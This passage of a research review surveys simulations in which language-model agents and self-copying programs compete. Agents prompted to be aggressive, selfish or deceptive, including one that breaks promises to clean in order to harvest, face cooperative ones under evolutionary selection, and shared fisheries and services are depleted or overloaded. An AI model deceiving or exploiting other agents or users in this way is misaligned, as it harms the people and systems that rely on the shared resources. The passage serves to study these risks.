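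Without mistakes, aggressive agents took over in a smaller percentage of runs than their starting share of the population for all twelve combinations of newer model and prompt style, even when they began as the majority. Mistakes removed much of this disadvantage. When aggressive agents began as the majority and mistakes were included, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. This exceeded their starting share under two prompt styles for Gemini 2.5 Flash (77% and 73%) and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro (70%).

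Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes make it easier to get away with aggression. When moves can go wrong, a partner that breaks a run of cooperation may not have meant to, so the case for retaliating is weaker. Mistakes also cause conflict between cooperators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 per round playing one another without mistakes, but only 2.07 with them. A shared service has a similar problem, since a burst of repeated requests might come from a greedy agent or a network fault.

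Prompting also changed how often aggressive agents took over. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticise and rewrite its strategies, the rate of takeovers from a starting majority rose from 12% to 59%. But the rewritten strategies were less destructive. Two of the original aggressive agents playing each other earned 1.00 per round, the payoff for constant defection, while two of the rewritten ones earned 2.43. A population of rewritten aggressors would therefore keep most of the benefit of cooperation, so the rate of aggressive takeovers is a poor measure of harm.

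Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, and another set might behave differently. A model from the same company coded each model's strategies, so differences between companies may partly reflect how well their models write code.

### Visible programs and messages

Agents that can inspect or talk to one another might find it easier to cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let each program read its opponent's source code. They used the model Kimi K2 to create three types of agent. Cooperative agents sought a high payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, deceptive agents could mislead their opponents, and plain maximisers were told only to score as much as possible. Each pair of agents revised their programs over ten rounds of play, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner entered the average payoffs into the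 replicator equation.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Plain maximisers took over in this game from every starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat takes only a few lines of code, while a reciprocal strategy for moving around a grid is much harder to write.

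Visible code therefore did not guarantee cooperation. The programs relied on their opponents' code most in the first round of revision and much less afterwards. Every agent's code was fully visible, so the experiment cannot show whether cooperators would have done worse if code had been hidden.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, compared the same agents with and without messages. The agents all ran the model Gemma 3 12B and chose each move during play instead of writing a program in advance. Neutral agents tried to maximise their payoff with no hidden motive, benevolent ones avoided exploiting others, and deceptive ones misled others for their own gain. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a 10% chance that any move would go wrong.

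Messages helped neutral agents recover from mistakes. After mutual defection, they returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages, compared with 9% without. A neutral agent that had defected could explain that it wanted to resume cooperating, and its partner had good reason to believe it, because neutral agents broke only 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 84% for deceptive agents.

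Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times to allow for uncertainty in the payoffs, and applied the replicator equation to each sample. Without messages, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of samples. With messages, selection eliminated deceptive agents, and an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of samples. Benevolent agents had only a slight advantage over neutral ones, so the result is stronger evidence that selection disfavours deception than that it favours benevolence.

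The opposite happened in a four-agent game. In each round, every agent chose either to harvest apples for itself or to clean up waste that would otherwise stop the apples from growing. Agents earned nothing for cleaning, and at least two had to clean each round to keep up with the waste.

| Average payoff per round | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| One deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
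| Each of its three benevolent companions | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Group total | 10.18 | 11.27 |

The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested instead, and the benevolent agents cleaned more than they had without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deceived agent could stop cooperating with the partner that had lied. In the four-player game, however, the benevolent agents could not stop the deceptive one from harvesting, and they would lose their own apples too if they stopped cleaning.

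Payoffs within groups in this game favour deception, although Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not run the replicator equation on it. A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79 per round, while each deceptive agent earned 3.32. Communication can make cooperation between two agents more profitable when messages are honest, but it can also help a defector exploit a group.

### Groups of four and sixty-four

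In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues moved from pairs to larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude, collective or selfish, in each of three games, for a total of 9,216. To avoid depending on a single word, the researchers expressed each attitude with four synonyms, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective or "opportunistic" for selfish.

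Two of the games were the public goods game and the common-pool resource game described earlier. In the third, the collective risk dilemma, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. Every agent receives 2 if enough contribute, and each non-contributor keeps 1 either way. In a group of four with two contributors, the contributors earn 2 each and the non-contributors earn 3 each. If only one agent contributes, it earns nothing and the others earn 1 each.

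In this game, a player gains from contributing only if that contribution tips the group over the threshold. If each other player contributes with a probability of one half, the chance of this is 37.5% in a group of four but about 10% in a group of 64. The expected loss from contributing therefore rises from 0.25 to about 0.8.

The simulation had 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In every generation, Willis and colleagues formed random groups of either four or 64 until each assistant had played in four games of 20 rounds. The assistants could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. Each user might then copy another's model and attitude under the Fermi rule. A model or attitude occasionally changed at random.

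Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% is the highest.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common-pool resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective share, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective share, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
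| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the selfish attitude dominated all three games and welfare collapsed. Welfare in the collective risk dilemma was 23%, close to the roughly 24% that universal defection scores. Universal defection scores above zero because the worst possible outcome is for 31 of the 64 agents to contribute in vain. GPT-5.4 Mini with the selfish instruction became the most common assistant in the public goods game, with 65% of users, and in the collective risk dilemma, with 80%.

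The collective attitude did better in groups of four, but selection worked against it in the public goods game and the collective risk dilemma, and slightly favoured it only in the common-pool game. Random changes were equally likely to produce either attitude, so the collective share would average 50% if payoffs had no effect. This baseline matters because new variants can be biased towards one behaviour. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule out such a bias in an earlier experiment.

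The low collective share in the collective risk dilemma is also less harmful than it looks. Agents with the collective instruction tended to contribute even when enough others already did, which lowered their own payoff by 1 and helped nobody. An agent that does not contribute in such a group earns more without harming anyone, so it is not a defector in the sense used here.

A user who asks for a considerate assistant may not get one, because the collective strategies varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. When the researchers tested the strategies against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents, collective strategies for the public goods game cooperated 68% of the time for Claude, 67% for GPT and 39% for Gemini. Selfish ones cooperated 8%, 9% and 14% of the time. In the common-pool game, strategies written under the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies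 than to those written under the other three synonyms.

Stronger selection made the difference between instruction and behaviour especially clear. When Willis and colleagues raised β, the intensity of selection, from 1 to 4 in the common-pool game with groups of four, 87% of users ended up with Gemini with the selfish instruction, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. In these small groups, Gemini's selfish strategies harvested with enough restraint to preserve the stock. Among groups of 64, even those made up entirely of Gemini assistants with the collective instruction achieved only about 50% of the attainable welfare.

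In the public goods game with groups of four, the collective share was 53% at β = 0.25, 40% at β = 1 and 18% at β = 4. The better users can see whose assistant earns most, the faster they may abandon assistants that hold back for the sake of others.

### Why small groups protect cooperators

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the higher collective shares in small groups. Some groups, by chance, consist entirely of collective agents. If these groups do much better than the rest, users may copy their members often enough to offset the losses of collective agents in mixed groups. When 40% of a large population is collective, a collective agent in a group of four has a 6.4% chance of having only collective companions. In a group of 64, the chance is about one in 10²⁵.

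If collective agents always contributed, being grouped together by chance would not be enough to offset the defector's advantage. That advantage, 0.5 on average in the four-player public goods game, already includes the groups in which everyone cooperates. Cooperators gain from meeting one another only if they also stop contributing when others defect.

Suppose that collective agents contribute in the first round and continue only if everybody else did, while selfish agents never contribute. Over 20 rounds in a group of four, each member of an all-collective group earns 40. In any other group, contributions stop after the first round, and a collective agent ends up with 0.5 less than it would have earned by never contributing. If x is the collective share of a large population, a collective agent's expected advantage over a selfish one is

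19x³ − 0.5

The first term is the extra 19 points from continued cooperation, multiplied by the chance of having three collective companions. The second is the loss from contributing in the first round. The advantage is positive when x exceeds about 30%. In a group of 64, the advantage becomes 19x⁶³ − 0.97, which is positive only when x exceeds about 95%. A population that starts half collective and half selfish would therefore move towards cooperation in groups of four and towards defection in groups of 64.

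Many real collective strategies were more forgiving than the strict rule in the example. Claude's and GPT's were closest on average to a rule that cooperates if at least one of three opponents did in the previous round. A lone defector can exploit such a group for the whole game. Gemini's were closest to the strict rule. They were the most common collective strategies in the public goods game with groups of four, with 17% of users, compared with 13% for Claude's and 9% for GPT's. This fits the idea that conditional cooperation protects cooperators, though Gemini's strategies may have differed in other ways too.

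Another test suggests that lucky groupings were not the main cause. Willis and colleagues had each assistant play 16 games per generation instead of four, which should have largely averaged out good and bad groupings. If luck had been the main cause, the collective share in the public goods game should have fallen, but it stayed at 40%.

These results depend on a simplified setting. Agents can only cooperate or defect, cannot talk, and do not rewrite their strategies during a game. Simulated users care only about payoffs, whereas real users may stay with a familiar brand or avoid the trouble of switching. Willis and colleagues therefore say the results show where selection pushes a population, but do not predict how quickly a real population would get there.

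### A society in which selfish agents did badly

The results most favourable to cooperation come from a much more detailed simulation. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues created a society of hunter-gatherers in which GPT-5-mini made each agent's decisions. Agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, exchanged messages, robbed and fought one another, and had offspring. They died when they ran out of health points or grew too old.

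Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who showed similar concern, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents only about themselves. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's types, and they had two rounds of messages and food sharing before each action. The other settings reduced the food, allowed only one round, or hid the types. Zhou and colleagues counted the runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

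| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in four of the 20 runs, fewer than any other type. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selfish agents were strongly disfavoured in every setting, but the counts support a weaker conclusion. Selfish agents did as well as reciprocal ones in the baseline and better than kin-focused ones in two other settings. Most settings had only four runs, so one different result would change a survival rate there by 25 percentage points.

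Other agents also acted against the selfish ones. In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed in the first step that the others eliminate the two selfish agents, whose types everyone could see. The others killed one at step 10 and the second at step 15, before either had offspring. Selfish agents also sometimes attacked each other because they saw each other as dangerous competitors.

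The design put selfish agents at another disadvantage. Newborns started with 3 health points, compared with 20 for the initial agents, and usually needed food from a parent to survive. Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as ones that reproduced but did not care for their offspring. A selfish lineage could therefore die out because parents neglected their young, even if selfishness towards other adults was advantageous. A copied software agent does not depend on its parent for food, so this part of the result provides little evidence about AI agents in shared environments.

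### What might explain the difference

These experiments differ in more than their results. The table compares them on the features most likely to matter.

| Experiment | Agents per interaction | Can agents tell who defected? | Can they refuse to help a particular agent? | How selfish agents fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Usually lost from an even start |
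| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma with messages | 2 | Yes, apart from mistakes | Yes | Deceptive agents died out |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, harvesting game | 4 | Yes | No | A lone deceptive agent earned most |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | 4 or 64 | No | No | Dominated in groups of 64 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Varied, starting from 8 agents | Yes | Yes | Survived in 4 of 20 runs |

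The evidence is clearest for group size, because Willis and colleagues varied it while keeping the models, strategies and copying rule the same. In the public goods game, however, a larger group both made a fully cooperative group much less likely and cut an agent's return on its own contribution from 0.5 to 0.03. Multiplying contributions by 32 instead of 2 in the group of 64 would keep the return at 0.5, but in the worked example this would lower the tipping point only from 95% to 89%. Most of the effect in that example therefore comes from the difficulty of sustaining conditional cooperation among so many agents.

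Small groups are not enough to suppress self-interested agents, however. The deceptive agent in the harvesting game prospered in a group of four, and the collective share in the collective risk dilemma was only 18% in groups of that size.

Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the copying rule or the population size might explain why his results differ from those of the 2026 experiment. The rule is unlikely to be the main reason, because both the Moran process and the Fermi rule favour agents that earn more, and aggressive agents usually earned less in the two-player games with an even start. Population size affects how often chance overrides a difference in earnings, but it does not make aggression more profitable.

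The effect of anonymity is harder to assess because no experiment removed it while keeping everything else the same. When Zhou and colleagues hid the agents' types, no selfish agents survived in any of the four runs. But the others could still recognise individuals and remember who had robbed them, so they could work out the types from behaviour. Knowing who defected also helps only if the others can act on it. In the harvesting game, everyone could see which agent was failing to clean, and it still earned the most.

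Communication alone does not explain the difference either. Messages hurt deceptive agents in pairs but helped them in the harvesting game. In the hunter-gatherer society, halving the rounds of communication left selfish agents' survival rate at 25%, although it eliminated kin-focused agents in all four runs. Zhou and colleagues warn that selfish agents may outcompete moral ones when communication is too burdensome, but with the rounds halved, reciprocal agents survived in three of the four runs and selfish agents in only one.

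Repeated contact matters mainly when agents can direct their response at a particular agent. The groups of 64 stayed together for 20 rounds, but an agent that stopped contributing in response to a defector also harmed every cooperator in the group. In the two-player games, which lasted up to 1,000 rounds, an agent could retaliate against the defector alone. No experiment here varied only the number of rounds, so it is uncertain how much the longer games mattered.

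The results varied most consistently with whether agents could refuse to help a particular agent. Selfish agents generally did badly where others could stop cooperating with them, exclude them from a hunt or attack them, and did better where everyone shared the benefits regardless of behaviour. The Coin Game is a partial exception, since plain maximisers took over even though each agent had only one opponent to retaliate against. Having a single opponent helps little if an agent's program cannot retaliate effectively.

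Real deployments can resemble either kind of experiment. Two coding agents that repeatedly review each other's changes are close to the two-player games, because each can respond to careless reviews by giving the other's requests lower priority. Hundreds of anonymous assistants on a rate-limited API are closer to the groups of 64, because an assistant that slows down frees capacity for greedy and restrained assistants alike and cannot reserve it for the restrained ones.

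## Programs that compete for a shared energy budget

In the experiments with language models, a rule outside the game compared the agents' payoffs and did the copying, so the agents did not have to set aside resources for it. A program that copies itself does have to, because copying uses the same processor time, memory and energy as its other work. If such a program gains by taking from its neighbours, and this depletes a resource that all of them need, it may limit its own spread.

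Simulations of self-copying programs and mathematical models of scarce resources show that competition for a limited shared resource can limit the spread of defectors. However, many defectors often remain, and sometimes their spread is limited only because they have badly damaged their environment.

### Parasites in Tierra

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, by the biologist Thomas Ray, describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Copying errors produced new variants. Once the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or had made many errors.

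Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single-bit change caused a program to miscalculate its length and produce offspring of only 45 instructions. These offspring lacked the code for copying, but they could run a neighbour's copying code on their own processors. Such programs could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy (Ray 1996, *parasites*). They took no processor time from their hosts, but as they multiplied they filled the memory, so other programs were deleted sooner.

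A parasite could reproduce only if it found a host's copying code nearby, usually within a few hundred instructions. Ray's *Ecology* explains that when hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed. These failures counted as errors, so the system deleted the parasites sooner and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

The parasites also helped some hosts survive competition with others. Ray ran 20 host types of different lengths together for 30 million instructions with mutation switched off, and only the eight shortest survived. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 15 host types survived alongside it.

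With mutation switched on, hosts also evolved defences. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites until parasites of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. Later programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, driving the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were closely related, and they evolved shorter forms that could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours. Programs of 27 instructions then invaded by intercepting that help.

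### How depletion can protect cooperators

Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, studied a public goods game in which the population can shrink. Their numerical examples use groups with eight places, some of which may be empty. Contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally among only the members present. With r = 3, a contributor gets back 0.375 units for each unit it contributes in a full group, but 1.5 units in a pair, which is a net gain.

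In this model, payoffs affect births. When defectors are common, payoffs and births fall and the population thins out. Groups become smaller, which makes contributing profitable, and the share of cooperators grows. Births then rise, groups fill up and the share of defectors grows again.

The model sets births per individual at z(f + b) and deaths at d, where z is the share of empty places, f is the average payoff from the game and b is a baseline birth rate, here 1. Solving its equations gives these outcomes:

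| Multiplier r | Death rate 0.8 | Death rate 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only defectors survive | Everyone dies out |
| 3 | Both survive, 9% cooperators | Both survive, 40% cooperators |
| 7 | Both survive, 90% cooperators | Only cooperators survive |

If groups were always full, defectors would take over in every case, because the multiplier r is below 8. At the higher death rate, a population that starts too small or with too many defectors dies out regardless of r.

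At r = 3, both types survive only because 69% of places are empty. With a death rate of 0.8, 91% of the survivors are defectors. Depletion keeps defectors from eliminating cooperators, but it does not make defectors rare. An operator would also be unlikely to consider a mostly empty system a success.

Depletion can also protect cooperators that meet in pairs. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) models individuals that receive resources from the environment and split in two once they have stored enough. Cooperators do not steal. Defectors spend a fixed amount of their own resources to steal from their partners, but cannot take more than the partner has. As defectors spread, cooperators become poorer and the average theft brings in less. Defectors keep stealing, but the shares of the two types stop changing when the average theft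 brings in only as much as the defector spends on it. The individuals need no memory or ability to recognise one another.

Requejo and Camacho estimate the final share of cooperators as

c / (s − s²/2M)

where c is the cost of each attempt, s is the most a defector can steal at once and M is the store at which an individual splits. Suppose M is 1,000 and s is 800. If each attempt costs 300, cooperators make up 300/480, or about 63%, of the population. If it costs 150, they make up 31%. The formula is a rough estimate that assumes deaths are rare, although simulations show the same general pattern.

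A larger supply of resources does not change these shares, because the population grows until each individual has as little as before. When Requejo and Camacho (2013) held the population size constant in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, defectors took over if resources were abundant, and cooperators survived only if resources fell below a threshold. The effect of adding capacity may therefore depend on whether the number of users grows to consume it. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) reports that cooperators and defectors can coexist if they need the resource only to reproduce, but that one of them dies out if they also need it to stay alive.

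### Stealing among random programs

These models specify in advance how individuals steal and reproduce. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) left both to evolution. It built on *Computational Life* (2024), in which self-copying programs emerged from random code.

Jha and colleagues started with 16,384 programs, each consisting of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. The simulation then repeated the following steps, which together make up an epoch:

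1. Every program receives 24 units of energy and can store up to 255.
2. The simulation joins each program to a partner, forming a 64-byte loop that both can read and overwrite.
3. The two programs run one instruction at a time, at a cost of 1 unit each. A program's chance of running next equals its share of the pair's energy, so one with 72 units takes about three-quarters of the turns against a partner with 24.
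4. The simulation cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population with their remaining energy.

The programs have no built-in command for reproduction. A program reproduces only if its code writes a copy of itself over its partner, so the population size never changes. A programmer can write an efficient replicator in 11 bytes. At 1 unit of energy per byte, copying it uses 11 of the 24 units supplied each epoch and leaves 13 to save.

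The programs can also use a STEAL instruction, which takes energy from the partner. In the main experiments, the stealing program receives only 80% of what the partner loses, and the rest disappears. Jha and colleagues classify a program as a defector if it steals while replicating, and as a cooperator if it does not.

If a theft takes 10 units, the program gains 8 and its partner loses 10. Each program's change in energy over one epoch, after paying for a copy, is then:

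| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 10 = 3 |
| Program steals | 13 + 8 = 21 | 13 + 8 − 10 = 11 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 21, R = 13, P = 11 and S = 3. Stealing earns a program 8 more units whatever its partner does, but each theft destroys 2 units, so two programs that steal from each other get 11 each instead of 13. If these payoffs alone determined growth, as in the replicator equation, stealing would take over a well-mixed population.

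### How common defectors became

When programs had random partners and kept mutating, self-copying programs emerged. Stealing remained uncommon at every theft size that Jha and colleagues tried, and also when programs could adjust how much they took.

Jha and colleagues switched mutation off to check whether it had been breaking the STEAL instruction faster than selection could spread it. They placed working replicators in 1% of a random population and, separately, STEAL instructions in 1%. Defectors settled at less than 20% of the population.

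Stealing might also have failed simply because it wasted energy. Jha and colleagues tested six theft sizes at four levels of efficiency, with ten runs for each combination. They also shortened STEAL to a single byte, which made it easier to evolve and harder for mutation to break.

| Units taken per theft | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of defectors | 11% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 23% | 30% |

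| Efficiency of theft | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of defectors | 21% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

On average, defectors were a minority at every theft size and efficiency level, though not always a small one. They did not become more common when theft was more efficient. The amount a defector gained per theft correlated only weakly (0.14) with the defectors' share.

These results are hard to reconcile with one explanation that Jha and colleagues offer, which is that defectors starve. In their theory, a program that steals with every write uses up the pair's energy before it can finish a copy if

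2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

where ε is the energy each program receives, L is the number of writes needed for a copy, α is the efficiency of theft and δ is the amount taken. With ε = 24 and L = 11, all but the smallest of the six theft sizes meet this condition at 25% efficiency, and none does at 95%. If starvation were the main check, defectors should have been much rarer at 25%, but their shares were almost the same.

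The formula also allows a program to keep taking energy that its partner no longer has. A program can take at most 24 units from a partner that has 24, and at 80% efficiency only 4.8 of them are lost in the transfer, so the pair would still have enough energy to make a copy. Starvation is more plausible when two defectors repeatedly take the same energy back from each other, because some is lost each time.

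Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the formula uses average energy, while the real amount fluctuates. They also conjecture that cooperators can recover from being rare because they save energy and so get more turns than defectors that are low on energy. The calculation behind this conjecture treats each program's share of the turns as fixed, although every theft changes that share.

One recorded encounter suggests that stealing may also fail because a program that steals can be damaged and then overwritten, losing the energy it took. A program that did not steal began with 200 units, and one that did began with 157. The stealing program took 16 units. The other program's first instruction then overwrote one of the stealing program's two STEAL instructions. The stealing program used the remaining one to take another 16 units, which put it ahead 179 to 165. But its damaged code soon led it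 to an instruction that made it halt, and the other program copied itself over all of it. Under the simulation's rules, the new copy inherited the stealing program's remaining 177 units, including the stolen energy.

### Current gains and earlier savings

Jha and colleagues used a much simpler model to examine how theft and copying interact. Each of its 1,000 agents either always cooperates or always defects, and the agents meet in random pairs. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2.

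In each pair, one agent's strategy replaces the other's. Each agent's chance of copying itself equals its share of the pair's energy. The new copy inherits the replaced agent's energy. Jha and colleagues changed only the order of events. They started with populations of 10% to 90% defectors.

| Order of events | Which type took over |
|---|---|
| Play the game, compare energy, copy | Defectors |
| Compare energy, play the game, copy | Cooperators |
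| Compare energy, copy, play the game | Cooperators |

Suppose a cooperator and a defector meet with 10 units of energy each. If they play before comparing energy, the cooperator ends up with 8 units and the defector with 13.5, so the defector has a 63% chance of copying itself. Exploiting the cooperator therefore makes the defector more likely to replace it.

If they compare energy first and then play, each has a 50% chance of replacing the other. The defector still gains 3.5 units from the game, but the winner's strategy ends up in both places with all 21.5 units, so a winning cooperator also gets what the defector gained by exploiting it. Mixed pairs now give neither type an advantage. The difference comes from pairs of the same type, in which cooperators gain energy and defectors lose it. Cooperators then start later encounters with more energy, and one with 30 units has a 75% chance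 of replacing a defector with 10.

If copying comes before the game, mixed pairs no longer exist by the time the agents play, so defectors have nobody to exploit.

Mutual defection destroys energy under all three orders, but defectors still win under one of them, so this waste is not enough to protect cooperators. In this model, the outcome depends on whether current gains or earlier savings determine which programs copy themselves. The Moran process uses current gains, as does a user who chooses an assistant by its latest result.

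The result also depends on what happens to the replaced agent's energy. If that energy disappeared and each new copy started with nothing, a winning defector would keep its 3.5 units while a winning cooperator would still have lost 2. Defectors could then accumulate more energy by exploiting cooperators, and the advantage of comparing energy before play might disappear.

In a further test, Jha and colleagues let the order of events evolve. Each agent inherited a strategy and one of the three orders, and the order inherited by the agent with more energy was more likely to apply. Cooperators took over when mutual defection reduced the agents' energy or left it unchanged. When mutual defection gave each agent 1 unit and exploiting a cooperator gave 5, cooperators still kept a substantial share of the population.

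### Unequal supplies and paid work

Jha and colleagues also placed the Z80 programs on a grid, where each could interact only with its four nearest neighbours. When every program received the same amount of energy, stealing remained uncommon both on the grid and with random partners. Programs on the grid evolved more complex code, probably because replicators could cluster with copies of themselves.

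The difference became much larger when some locations received more energy than others. With random partners, the population collapsed into simple programs that stored little energy. On the grid, efficient replicators emerged in the energy-rich areas and later spread to poorer ones, and the population kept far more of its energy and complexity. The experiment does not show that defectors took over, but it does show that a well-mixed population can do badly under unequal supplies even without such a takeover.

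In another version, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing arithmetic. A program could work alone by adding a fixed number to its input, or it could add its input to its partner's, which rewarded both. Each program received 120 units if both chose the solo task and 144 if both chose the joint task. If they chose differently, the solo worker received 168 and the joint worker 48. This too is a prisoner's dilemma, but the programs came to favour the joint task. Stealing increased and then declined. Programs on the grid completed the joint task more often than those with random partners.

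The limit on storage may have made cooperation easier. A program that already holds 111 units reaches the maximum of 255 with a reward of 144, so it gains nothing from the larger reward for defecting. Cooperation also depended on easy access to the partner's input. When programs had to find their own way to pass that input on, they completed the joint task much less often and the solo task more often.

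The more free energy the programs received, the fewer tasks they solved. Jha and colleagues tried supplies of 12 to 64 units per epoch before choosing 24. Programs starved before they could copy themselves if the supply was too low, but if it was too high, they could get all the energy they needed from the environment, and how they treated one another mattered less. The main results therefore come from a level of scarcity the researchers chose to avoid both extremes.

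### Theft, overwriting and open memory

A change in the rules could make stealing common. In one variation on the grid, programs holding more than 128 units no longer received free energy, and the program with more energy always ran first. Programs could also use a SHARE instruction, which passed energy to a partner without loss. A program above the limit could share enough to qualify for free energy again and later get the shared energy back from its partner.

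When each instruction drew energy from the program that ran it and each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. When each instruction instead drew energy from the program whose memory it used, sharing became dominant. When the simulation chose at random which program ran first, neither behaviour became common in a way that raised the population's energy. Selection for energy can therefore favour or suppress theft, depending on how the environment supplies and deducts energy.

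Jha and colleagues' definition of cooperation is also narrow. A "cooperative" program leaves its partner's energy alone but still reproduces by overwriting its partner's code, which is itself selfish judged by its effect on that partner. The experiments show that one wasteful kind of selfishness can remain uncommon, but not that the programs became harmless, since they continue to destroy one another.

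In the Z80 experiments, every program had full access to its partner's memory, so it could overwrite a defector's STEAL instruction. Programs in Tierra could read and run one another's code but could not change it. Parasites there relied on their hosts' code, and hosts defended themselves by resisting parasites or capturing their processors.

Jha and colleagues compare this open access to that among AI agents that share prompts and problem-solving tools, but note that many systems restrict access to an agent's internal state. An agent that cannot alter a defector's code must either limit the damage another way, such as by refusing to deal with the defector, or rely on an operator to step in.

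## Language-model agents competing for scarce capacity

Language-model agents that depend on the same limited bandwidth, machine or stock can deprive one another just by doing their jobs, whereas the energy-limited programs deprived their neighbours by running an instruction to steal. An agent that needs data from a busy service will retry when its first request fails, and each retry delays other requests.

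The harm can take three forms. Overload occurs when agents together request more than a system can serve at once, and service recovers once demand falls. Depletion occurs when they use up a stock faster than it regrows, which leaves less for later. Exclusion occurs when one agent prevents others from using the resource, even if there is enough for all.

An agent that overloads a shared resource waits along with everyone else, and one that depletes it loses its own future harvest, so scarcity can eventually remove the advantage of greed. But an agent that locks out its rivals keeps the resource to itself, which benefits it more when the resource is scarcer.

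### Depletion in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether language-model agents would deplete a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a resource such as a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit. If each agent catches 10 tonnes, the 50 left grow back to 100. If each tries to catch 12 every month, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, and the third round of catches empties the lake.

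Only the most powerful models sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the models not working out how their catches would later affect the group. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. An agent could therefore help deplete the fishery without meaning to take more than its share.

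In Willis and colleagues' common-pool game, newer models managed a regrowing stock well in groups of four but not in groups of 64. Unlike these models, the GovSim agents could talk to each other and chose their catches month by month, so comparing the two sets of results does not show how much models have improved. The results do suggest that foresight is not enough to manage a shared stock well in a large group.

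### Overload with an unknown limit

Agents may also overload a system because none of them knows how much it can serve. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents did not know this capacity or how many other agents there were. Each ran a small, old language model such as GPT-2, because Johnson was interested in devices like cars and infusion pumps, which cannot always rely on a connection to a larger model.

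In each round, an agent's model received a list of how many agents had requested the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Outside code, which did know the capacity, converted the prediction into f, the probability that the next round's demand would fit. The agent then requested the resource with probability

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 trusts the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If f is 20%, the first requests the resource 20% of the time and the second 80%. When demand fitted, agents that had made a request gained 1 point and those that had held back lost 1. When demand exceeded capacity, those that had held back gained 1 and the others lost 1.

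Johnson compared five kinds of population by how often they overloaded the system:

| Population | Capacity for fewer than half the agents | Capacity for more than 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses weighted to match capacity | Fewest overloads | More than the last two |
| Identical models that learn | Most overloads | More than the last two |
| Diverse models that do not learn | In between | More than the last two |
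| Diverse models that learn | Many | Almost none |
| Diverse models that learn and form groups | Many, but fewer than without groups | Almost none, but slightly more than without groups |

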